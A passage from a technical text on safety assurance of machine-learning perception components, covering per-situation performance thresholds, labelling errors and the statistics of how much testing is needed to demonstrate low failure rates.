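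Human performance can also be a low standard. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from one European region in which drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. Trains' long stopping distances probably explain part of this. In German field tests, drivers typically saw a person on the track from 240 metres by day but from less than 60 metres at night. A detector with the same range would match the driver, but if a better camera could see much farther at night for little money, the ALARP principle would require it.

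### Choosing a route

| Route | What has to be true | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Control error | The team knows how the vehicle responds to a wrong value and how long errors last | A limit on the size and duration of errors |
| Simulation | The simulated vehicle and traffic behave like real ones, and the errors resemble the component's | Dangerous combinations of error and scenario, without their frequency |
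| Human vision | Human performance is acceptable, and the test resembles the real task | A range of image conditions the component must tolerate |

Control error is the natural starting point when the component outputs a number that feeds a well-understood controller, as in lane keeping or altitude control. This route takes the least effort of the three and is the easiest for an assessor to check, since every step is written down. It works less well when the vehicle's response depends on other road users. In that case a simulator search is worth the extra effort, particularly if the company expects to replace the detector several times but keep the rest of the vehicle.

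Human vision is a suitable basis for thresholds when people already do the task acceptably with the same kind of image. It is of little use for lidar or radar, whose data people do not normally read, or for tasks automated because of human error. Unlike the other routes, it sets a threshold only for how well a component tolerates degraded images. A component that tolerates as much frost as a person may still miss too many pedestrians on a clear day.

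Engineers can also use one route to check another. In a simulator, they could feed the lane-centring car a position error of 0.66 metres for 143 frames, and then one of 3 metres for 100 frames, which the written requirement also allows. If the car leaves its lane in the second test, the requirement is wrong, however accurate the lane detector is.

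## Setting boundaries for separate operating conditions

The lane-centring limits hold only for the conditions in which Shahbeigi and colleagues derived them. The car must also stay in its lane at night and in rain, and a single accuracy figure for all these conditions depends on how much of the testing was done in each. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the figure there would be 90.7%.

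The right mix of conditions makes the average correct, but that average can still hide a dangerous condition, as the shuttle's average risk hid the greater danger at night. Engineers therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night, and judge each situation separately.

### Tying each requirement to a partial domain

AMLAS separates performance requirements, which specify how well a component must do its job, from robustness requirements, which specify the conditions in which it must keep doing so. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the two by attaching each performance requirement to one or more partial operational domains. These are subsets of the full domain, and together they must cover all of it. For example, "recall must exceed 0.910" becomes "recall must exceed 0.910 on a highway in sunshine".

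Engineers start with one partial domain, such as a sunny highway, and create a second by changing a condition that affects the model, such as sun to rain. They merge the two and repeat the process until the merged domain contains every condition that matters to the component. To limit the number of combinations, they leave out conditions that don't matter, but record each omission so that an assessor can compare the result with the full domain.

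Leaving out an operating condition also requires evidence. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that road surface matters for lane detection but air temperature may not. However, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's image. Temperature could therefore affect lane detection through the camera, even if it doesn't affect the painted lane markings.

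The requirement itself may also have to change between partial domains. On ice, a car may brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², which doubles its stopping distance at 50 km/h to about 96 metres. Detecting stop signs within 80 metres is then no longer enough, however high the recall. The designers must require a longer detection range on ice, lower the speed or exclude icy roads.

### A pedestrian detector in sun, rain and fog

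In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured how much one object detector's performance varies between situations. They trained YOLOv12 on images from *BDD100K* (2018), a public collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images it detected.

| Situation | People found | Recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
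|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 |

The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the total. If the detector had missed all of them, its overall recall would still round to 0.653.

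The last three columns come from subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure. If the detector finds r people and misses s, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In fog, belief is 5/24, disbelief is 17/24 and uncertainty is 2/24. The three always add up to 1. With no data, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

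Herd and colleagues calculate a single expected recall by multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate and adding the result to the belief. The base rate is the recall they would assume without data, which they set to 0.5. The expected recall in fog is therefore 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 increases this figure from 0.217 to 0.283 but hardly changes the figure for clear days.

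The expected value can mislead when there is very little data. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues prefer their expected recall of 0.33 to the measured 0%, since one miss proves little. But belief is zero, so the whole 0.33 comes from the base rate. The useful number is the uncertainty of 0.67, because it indicates that the detector's recall for trucks on foggy nights is still largely unknown.

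### Weighting situations by exposure

A fault tree usually needs one figure for the component, so Herd and colleagues also combine the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. In its simplest form, the overall recall is

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

where wᵢ is the share of people whom the car encounters in situation i and Rᵢ is the recall there. On an imaginary route where 90% of encounters are on clear days, 8% on rainy nights and 2% in fog at dawn or dusk, the overall recall is 0.90 × 0.650 + 0.08 × 0.581 + 0.02 × 0.227 = 0.636.

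The full method also includes each situation's uncertainty, and the uncertainty about how often it occurs, in the total. For people in the BDD100K images, the expected recall is 0.653 with or without this weighting, as it should be when the weights come from the same images. The uncertainty is about 21 times larger than when all detections are pooled, but it is still only 0.0017, so a reader of the combined result has no reason to suspect a problem in fog.

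The weights can also be wrong, because the method in its general form multiplies the probabilities of separate conditions, such as weather and time of day, as if they were independent. Suppose 2% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk. Multiplication gives 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk, but if half of the driving in fog occurs at those times, the true share is 1%. Wiesbrock's method, which he demonstrates for automatic trains, avoids this error by having engineers specify how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

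### Acceptable, unacceptable and undetermined situations

Herd and colleagues do not set an acceptance threshold. Suppose recall must be at least 0.60 in every situation. A situation is acceptable if its whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 0.60, and unacceptable if the whole interval is below. If the interval spans the threshold, the situation is undetermined.

| Situation | Recall | 95% interval | State |
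|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 0.653 | 0.65 to 0.66 | Acceptable |
| Clear day | 0.650 | 0.64 to 0.66 | Acceptable |
| Rainy night | 0.581 | 0.53 to 0.63 | Undetermined |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 0.227 | 0.08 to 0.45 | Unacceptable |

The detector passes on its overall recall, although it fails in fog and may fail on rainy nights.

The 0.60 threshold is only an illustration, not a safety standard. A threshold of 0.70 would make all three situations unacceptable. A real threshold would also have to focus on the people the car could hit.

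The uncertainty value alone cannot show which situations are undetermined. It is 16 times higher in fog than on rainy nights, yet of the two, only the fog result is clear. The uncertainty value depends only on the number of observations, but whether a situation is undetermined also depends on how far the measured recall is from the threshold. If the true recall in fog were 0.60, a detector would find 5 or fewer of 22 people only about 4 times in 10,000.

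That calculation and the intervals assume independent detections. Several people often appear in the same image, and a detector that misses one of them in thick fog will probably miss the others, so the true intervals are wider. The clear-day result would remain acceptable even if the 4,242 detections were worth only 350 independent ones, but the fog result is less secure. If the 22 people appeared in only five images, and the detector found nearly everyone in one image and nobody in the rest, the evidence would be closer to one success in five. The interval would then run from about 0.01 to 0.72, and fog would be undetermined. Herd and colleagues report the number of people but not the number of images, so anyone using these results in a safety case would have to supply it.

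### Choosing what to do in each state

An acceptable situation can stay in the operational design domain. For the others, the designers have four main choices.

| Choice | Where it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the domain | Unacceptable or undetermined situations | A way for the vehicle to recognise the situation |
| Retrain the detector | Unacceptable situations | New training images and a new test in every situation |
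| Gather more test data | Undetermined situations | Enough separate examples of the situation |
| Add a safeguard | Unacceptable or undetermined situations | Evidence that the safeguard works in that situation |

Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where recall is too low and uncertainty is small, and testing more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is large. They place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but the recall they report for it, 0.23, does not look adequate. More testing would measure the detector's recall in fog more precisely, but would be unlikely to show that it is acceptable. The designers should first exclude fog or change the system, and then collect fog images to test the new version.

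Rainy nights are a better case for further testing. If the true recall is about 0.58, showing that it is below 0.60 would take roughly 2,700 independent detections instead of 375. Until then, the car should not rely on the detector on rainy nights.

Retraining the detector can improve its performance in fog but worsen it on clear days, so the old test results no longer apply to any condition. A safeguard leaves the detector unchanged, but it has to fail for different reasons than the detector does, so a second camera would add little in fog. Driving more slowly may be more useful, because the car then needs to detect people only at shorter distances, where fog hides less. The designers would have to set a new requirement for that speed and measure recall at those distances.

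### When there are too many situations

Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. Ten conditions with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, situations. Even if the 24,650 people in the BDD100K test were spread evenly over them, most situations would contain nobody. More situations also mean more chances of a wrong verdict. With 95% intervals, a situation just below the threshold has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so among 100 such situations, two or three would probably pass.

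Degraded cameras alone produce many operating conditions. In their camera study, Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors, such as a misaligned lens, scratches, low light and an unstable power supply. They give each factor two or three states and build a separate grid of state combinations for each of five groups of factors.

| Group of factors | Situations |
|---|---|
| Differences between manufactured cameras | 72 |
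| Changes over time | 36 |
| Use of the vehicle | 108 |
| Environment | 12 |
| Interactions with other parts of the vehicle | 24 |

Multiplying the states in each group gives 288 situations in total. Shahbeigi and colleagues remove the impossible combinations, but these number only 36, leaving 252 situations. Almost all of the reduction comes from keeping the groups separate, because combining the five grids would give more than 80 million situations. But with separate grids, no situation includes both a scratched lens (use) and low light (environment), although a scratch may matter most at night, when it scatters the light of oncoming headlamps.

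Some of the states are also defined circularly. A "low" level of scratching is one that the AI can tolerate, and a "high" level is one that impairs detection. Classifying a scratch therefore requires testing the detector first, and any detector meets a requirement to work with "low" scratching by definition. A measurable limit, such as the share of the lens that scratches cover, would avoid this. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a method but do not test a detector, and they leave the choice of which situations to test first to future work.

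Another way to limit the number of situations is to search only small combinations of conditions. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of images with high error rates and combines at most two conditions at a time. For ten conditions with three values each, this gives 435 overlapping groups instead of 59,049 situations, and each image counts towards 55 of the groups. The search would find a weakness in rain at night but could miss one that appears only when three conditions combine, such as on wet cobbles at night.

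Wiesbrock suggests dividing the operating domain into situations until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically for a real domain, but argues that even a rough division gives better estimates than none. Engineers can also merge situations that have similar failure rates and consequences.

### When the condition labels are wrong

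An image with the wrong weather label counts towards the wrong situation, and results for situations with little data are very sensitive to this. If 1% of the people seen on clear days (about 42) were mislabelled as seen in fog, recall in fog would appear to be about 0.50 instead of 0.23, and the state would change from unacceptable to undetermined.

Herd and colleagues tested this by moving up to half of the clear-day results into other situations, and the results for fog became steadily more optimistic. They report that uncertainty rose as they moved more results, but under their formula it must fall in the situation that receives them. Adding 42 people would lower it from 0.083 to 0.030, so the fog result would look better and more certain than it should.

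Labelling errors of this size are realistic. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) compared automatic weather labels with human ones on 7,450 driving images, and the two agreed on 84%. Some disagreements have no right answer. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene with snow on the ground and raindrops on the lens, which most models labelled as snowy and the human annotators as rainy. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) found that the accuracy of automatic labels varied substantially with the weather, possibly in part because models and annotators interpret the categories differently.

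Several annotators can reduce these errors. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) used three people to label each of about 504,000 images, kept a label if at least two agreed, and otherwise marked it as unknown or excluded it. But ambiguous images may also be hard for the detector, so leaving them out could make its results look better.

CUBICS can instead divide a result between situations. If the probability is 80% that an image shows rain and 20% that it shows fog, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in fog. The accuracy of these counts depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

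Gannamaneni and colleagues correct the error rates afterwards. They check 60 images for each label by hand to estimate how often it is right. Suppose labels for dark and light clothing are each right 80% of the time, and a detector misses 17% of people labelled as wearing dark clothes and 8% of the others. If x and y are the true miss rates for dark and light clothes, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.17 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.08

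The solution is x = 0.20 and y = 0.05, so the wrong labels had hidden part of the difference. The correction assumes that the detector does no worse on people with wrong labels than on others with the same clothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. They tested the method on celebrity portraits, for which the true labels were available. For the seven groups with the highest corrected error rates, the uncorrected rates were all too low, and the corrected rates were too high in six. For example, the classifier failed on 51% of people with a hat and no beard, while the uncorrected estimate was 33% and the corrected estimate was 69%. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but it could lead designers to exclude an acceptable situation.

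### When failures cluster or nobody foresaw the condition

A detector can have an acceptable average error rate in a situation and still often miss one group of people. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a different detector on BDD100K, leaving out the smallest pedestrians. Its average error rate was about 6%, but in sharp images it was 22% for partly hidden people and 21% for people in dark clothes. These corrected estimates are rough because the "sharp image" label was right only about half the time. On another set of street scenes, a different model had an error rate of about 10% for adults with dark skin, compared with an average of 1.5%, although the skin-colour labels were also unreliable.

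These groups cut across weather and time of day, so a grid of driving conditions would not reveal them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that the boundaries engineers draw for a whole system do not always match the differences in the data that affect the learned component. For instance, the detector may respond to low contrast whether it comes from fog, dusk or a dark coat.

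Engineers can divide operating conditions more finely if their data has more detailed labels. *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset* (Heidecker, Susetzky et al.) adds 11 attributes to about 80,000 images, including illumination, reflections and whether the windscreen is clear. Each division leaves fewer people in each group, so it makes sense to divide only where the failures suggest a pattern.

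Some listed combinations of operating conditions never occur in testing. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse vehicle with 16 possible situations, based on four yes/no conditions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby. In the paper's example, the probability of failure at each step is 1% when none of the conditions holds and 7% when only a person is nearby.

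They drop any situation that does not occur in testing, and acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous ones. If the vehicle never met a person and another vehicle in a doorway during testing, that combination would add nothing to the calculated risk. It would be safer to keep it in the grid as undetermined. CUBICS does this automatically, because it assigns an uncertainty of 1 to any situation without data.

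Neither approach helps with a condition that nobody listed, such as smoke from a roadside fire. Herd and colleagues accept that their overall figure cannot account for such conditions. Some search methods could reveal a missing condition because they group a model's failures by visual similarity instead of using a list. But when Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three of these methods on the celebrity portraits, they found it hard to tell what the images in the worst groups had in common. Designers can also reserve part of the risk target for unlisted conditions and assume that the component always fails in them, as Kläs and colleagues do for use outside the operational design domain. They would still have to estimate how often unlisted conditions occur, and the test data are little help with that.

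## Showing before deployment that a threshold is met

A test before release covers a limited number of signs, pedestrians or patients, and the component will later encounter others. The test can therefore show, at a stated level of confidence, that the failure rate is below a certain value under similar conditions, but not that the component will never fail. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how low the permitted failure rate is.

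### Testing without a failure

Suppose a component fails on each sign with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through n signs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a component at its limit can pass a short test by luck, so testers choose n large enough to make this unlikely. For 95% confidence they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the test needs about 3/p signs. For a rate of p per hour, it needs about 3/p hours.

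| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle camera, with a map as backup | 4 × 10⁻³ per sign | 750 signs |
| Runway sign component | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs |
| Shuttle, fatal collision from any cause | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| Shuttle, fatal collision after running a stop sign | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |

At two signs per flight, an airline would need 7,500 flights to collect 15,000 encounters. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years to accumulate the hours in the last row.

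These are the shortest possible tests because they allow no failures. For the runway component, a test that allows one failure needs about 24,000 signs to give the same confidence, and a test that allows two needs about 31,000. Testers have to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. If they extend the test after each failure until the component passes, they give a bad component several chances to pass.

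A failure-free test also rejects many components that meet the requirement. A component that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of classifying 15,000 signs without a miss. Even one with a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74% chance. Developers therefore need either a component far better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some failures.

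### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

Software engineers worried about the same arithmetic long before they used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

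Engineers can also track how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and extrapolate from the trend, but reaching the target this way can also take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

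Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Common faults appear early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing can rule out. Retraining a neural network makes this problem worse because it can change the model's output for any image.

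Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand without failure. For even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the observer would first need to see 10⁹ failure-free hours. A good development record also adds limited assurance. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the next product a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

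*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of argument to cars. Its benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the rate to within 20%, which requires observing about 96 deaths, would take the same cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

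Phil Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that even a known death rate would not settle whether the public accepts a vehicle, because acceptance also depends on where the risk is concentrated, for instance whether the vehicle transfers risk from one group to another or drives negligently.

### Replies to the infeasibility argument

Nobody seriously disputes the arithmetic. The replies are mostly ways of reducing what a test has to show.

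Designers can give the component an easier target. The runway sign component may miss 2 signs in 10,000 because the pilots are also watching, and a test on 15,000 signs is large but feasible. This works only if the other safeguards fail for different reasons. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs fail together more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. A fault tree can replace an impossible test of the whole system with a feasible test of each part, but the safety case then has to justify treating the parts as independent.

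Tests can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in about 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Aircraft rarely pass No Entry signs, and a computer can process a recorded approach quickly. The obstacle for the runway component is therefore obtaining recordings of 15,000 separate encounters, not computing time. Running the same recordings again provides no new evidence.

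Another reply is that very reliable systems do exist, even though nobody could have demonstrated their reliability in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The evidence for their reliability came from many switches in use. Vehicle manufacturers can collect field data too, but only after exposing people to the risk.

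According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, yet states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Lowering the requirement to what tests can show would be a poor solution. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

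### How many images does the runway sign detector need?

The runway sign detector also has a per-frame requirement, which is easier to test than the per-sign limit. Pai's derivation requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 and a true miss rate of at most 0.124. The test set has to be large enough to keep the difference between the measured and true rates small.

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a measured rate differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance ε. For n independent images, this probability is at most

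δ = 2e^(−2nε²)

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The numerator is then 7.60 and the denominator 0.000288, so the test needs 26,393 images. Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, although how often a test of this size gives a misleading result (δ) is unrelated to how often the component may fail (the target).

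Hoeffding's inequality holds for any miss rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. A rate near 10% varies less, so testers who are willing to assume a normal distribution need fewer images. Pai mentions this alternative without giving a number. The formula is

n = z²p(1 − p) / ε²

This formula gives about 6,800 images with p = 0.1 and z = 3.29, the value for δ = 0.001. Under either formula, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images.

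Both numbers hold only if the images are independent, but the 12 frames in a clip come from one approach and show the same sign in the same conditions. If the misses in any two frames of a clip have correlation ρ, the clip counts as only 12/(1 + 11ρ) independent frames. The table applies this correction to the 6,800 images from the normal approximation.

| Correlation between frames | Frames needed | Separate approaches needed |
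|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,800 | 560 |
| 0.2 | 21,700 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 44,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 81,200 | 6,800 |

Approaches can also be correlated. A thousand approaches to the same five signs provide a lot of evidence about those signs but little about signs at other airports. Testers should therefore report the number of signs and airports as well as frames, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between signs. They also need to keep all the frames of a sign in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the network is tested on images that are almost the same as ones it was trained on.

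Passing this test shows only that the network meets its per-frame requirement. The developers must still show that the component meets its per-sign limit, which requires the 15,000 encounters unless they have other kinds of evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a component before the final test, for example from design reviews or an earlier version. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it ordinarily needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the failure rate and assumes the worst about everything else.

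For example, the assessors may be able to defend a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, a design goal stricter than the limit p. The worst case consistent with this belief has all of the probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. A component just above the limit is the kind of bad component most likely to survive the test. After n failure-free signs, the assessors' confidence that the component meets its limit is at least

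θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the runway component, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the design goal is ten times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Prior confidence that the component meets the design goal | Failure-free signs needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0 |

Well-founded prior confidence of 90% reduces the testing required by almost three quarters. In the last row, assessors who are already 95% sure need no test at all. This is the method's weakness, because a manufacturer could avoid testing by being overconfident. The safety case has to support the prior with evidence separate from the test, and Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for development methods suggests that such evidence rarely justifies a high figure.

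The method does not make very low failure rates testable either. With a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a design goal of 10⁻⁹ and prior confidence of 90%, a fleet would still have to drive 83 million hours without a failure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used this kind of inference to improve on Kalra and Paddock's analysis of road testing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which Zhao co-authored, notes that the 2020 study did not discuss where the prior knowledge would come from. The newer paper's method aims to provide some of that knowledge.

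### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. An ordinary test checks the model only at the test images themselves. Their method also checks slightly altered versions of each image, and gives more weight to the kinds of image that occur often. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into regions so small that every input in a region has the same correct label.
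2. Estimate how often inputs from each region occur in use. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile.
3. Give the model many random inputs from each region and count the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each region's error rate by its frequency and add the results.

The result is a weighted average, like the pedestrian detector's overall recall, but over regions far smaller than weather conditions. The first step relies on the observation that, in common image collections, two images with different labels always differ by some minimum amount in their pixels. If a region is smaller than that minimum, one label applies to all of it.

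Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 or 250,000 regions.

| Data set | Error on test points | Estimated probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent actual use. If the test points also represent actual use, both columns estimate the same quantity, but with sparse data the estimates differ almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. Chance may also explain part of the gap if the test sets were small.

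A more worrying explanation is that Dong and colleagues take the model's own majority answer as the correct label in any region with no labelled data. A model that is wrong throughout such a region therefore gets a perfect score there. Sparse data leave more regions without labels, which fits the pattern in the table. Dong and colleagues accept that trusting the majority answer is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

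The reported uncertainty also looks too small. For the main example, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This limit follows from the paper's formula only if the figure printed as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the upper limit is about 0.9%, which is still only half the error measured on the test points. An assessor should ask for the ordinary test error alongside the new estimate, and for an explanation if the new estimate is much lower.

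Photographs have too many regions to check them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate frequencies in that compressed form, and check a random sample of regions around images they already have.

One of their case studies is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a water tank. A hazard analysis showed how a wrong classification could bring the vehicle too close to an object or cause a collision. They compared a normally trained detector with one that had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of an error, but mean average precision on the test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

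The other vehicle was a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and its average precision for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall, even though it tolerates small changes better.

Neither study demonstrates that a vehicle is safe enough. Dong and colleagues wanted to derive the underwater vehicle's target from the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found that historical data were lacking. Their results illustrate how to calculate the error probability, but they had no threshold to compare it with.

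The method rests on seven assumptions. Besides the two about labels in small regions and the one about empty regions, Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded data represent actual use and that inputs are spread evenly within each region. They also treat the estimates for different regions as independent, and for photographs they ignore the uncertainty in each region's frequency and error rate. The assumption about recorded data is probably the hardest to defend, since developers often collect equal numbers of each class so that the model learns them all. The regions also cover only tiny visual changes, such as a little noise on a stop sign, but not the same sign half hidden by a branch. Developers therefore still need test images of hidden signs, even if the error rate within the regions is low.

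### Problems that more data does not solve

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance. It does not reduce errors that affect the whole sample in the same way.

One such error is a wrong estimate of how often each condition occurs. Suppose the runway component misses 1 clean sign in 10,000 and 1 worn sign in 100. If 1% of the signs on its routes are worn, it misses about 2 in 10,000 overall and just meets its limit. If 3% are worn, it misses about 4 in 10,000, twice the limit. Testers could measure both miss rates perfectly and still get the overall rate wrong, so they also have to survey the signs to find out how many are worn. This takes less work than it might seem because, as Dong and colleagues note, data about frequency of use do not need manual labels.

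Developers also collect test images to find failures. Burton recommends test data that represent the conditions of use and can reveal failures, including unusual cases. The two aims conflict. If testers add hundreds of worn signs to find weaknesses, the overall miss rate no longer reflects normal operation. They can keep two test sets or weight the extra signs by their real frequency.

Simulated images have a similar weakness. If simulated signs are cleaner or better lit than real ones, a million simulated approaches will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. Dong and colleagues consider simulation acceptable only if developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and confirm the results with some real-world tests. For the runway detector, the developers could film a few hundred real approaches, recreate each in the simulator and check whether the network misses the same signs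 in both. If the misses differ, the simulated results may still help to find faults, but they should not count towards the 15,000 encounters.

Wrong labels can hide failures. Kläs and colleagues calculate the effect for the stop-sign detector with a target miss rate of 0.002. In a test of 100,000 independent images, each with a stop sign, the detector must miss fewer than 149 to show with 99.99% confidence that it meets the target. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, there must be fewer than 64 recorded misses, assuming the worst case in which every wrong label hides a miss. At a label error rate of 0.2%, the hidden misses alone could reach the target, so no test result could show that the detector meets it.

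Assuming the worst case is pessimistic, but a milder assumption would be hard to justify. Images that people find difficult to label are often difficult for the detector too, so wrong labels and misses tend to occur together. Testers can estimate the rate of wrong labels by having several people label the same images. To lower that rate, they have to check the labels more carefully, because adding images with the same rate of wrong labels leaves it unchanged.

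Reusing a test set gives a bad component more chances to pass. A component exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures. If a team tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team might then release that version and report only its result. If the number of versions is fixed in advance, the testers can correct for the repeated testing by requiring 99.75% confidence for each, which roughly doubles the test from 15,000 signs to 30,000.

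This correction is not enough if developers look at the failures and retrain the model to remove them. The test images have then become training data, and a good result shows only that the model has learned those images. To avoid this, someone outside the development team keeps a sealed test set, runs the final model on it once and reports the result. If the model fails, the team needs new images for the next attempt. Collecting images of rare events is expensive, so a company has a strong incentive to reuse the old ones.

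Teams can also choose the threshold after seeing the results. A team that measures a recall of 87% can set the requirement at 85% and write a plausible justification for it. The lane-centring study came close to this when its researchers lowered the required accuracy partly because of offline validation results. A component is bound to meet a threshold set this way, because the threshold describes how the component already performs.

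### The IDx-DR trial

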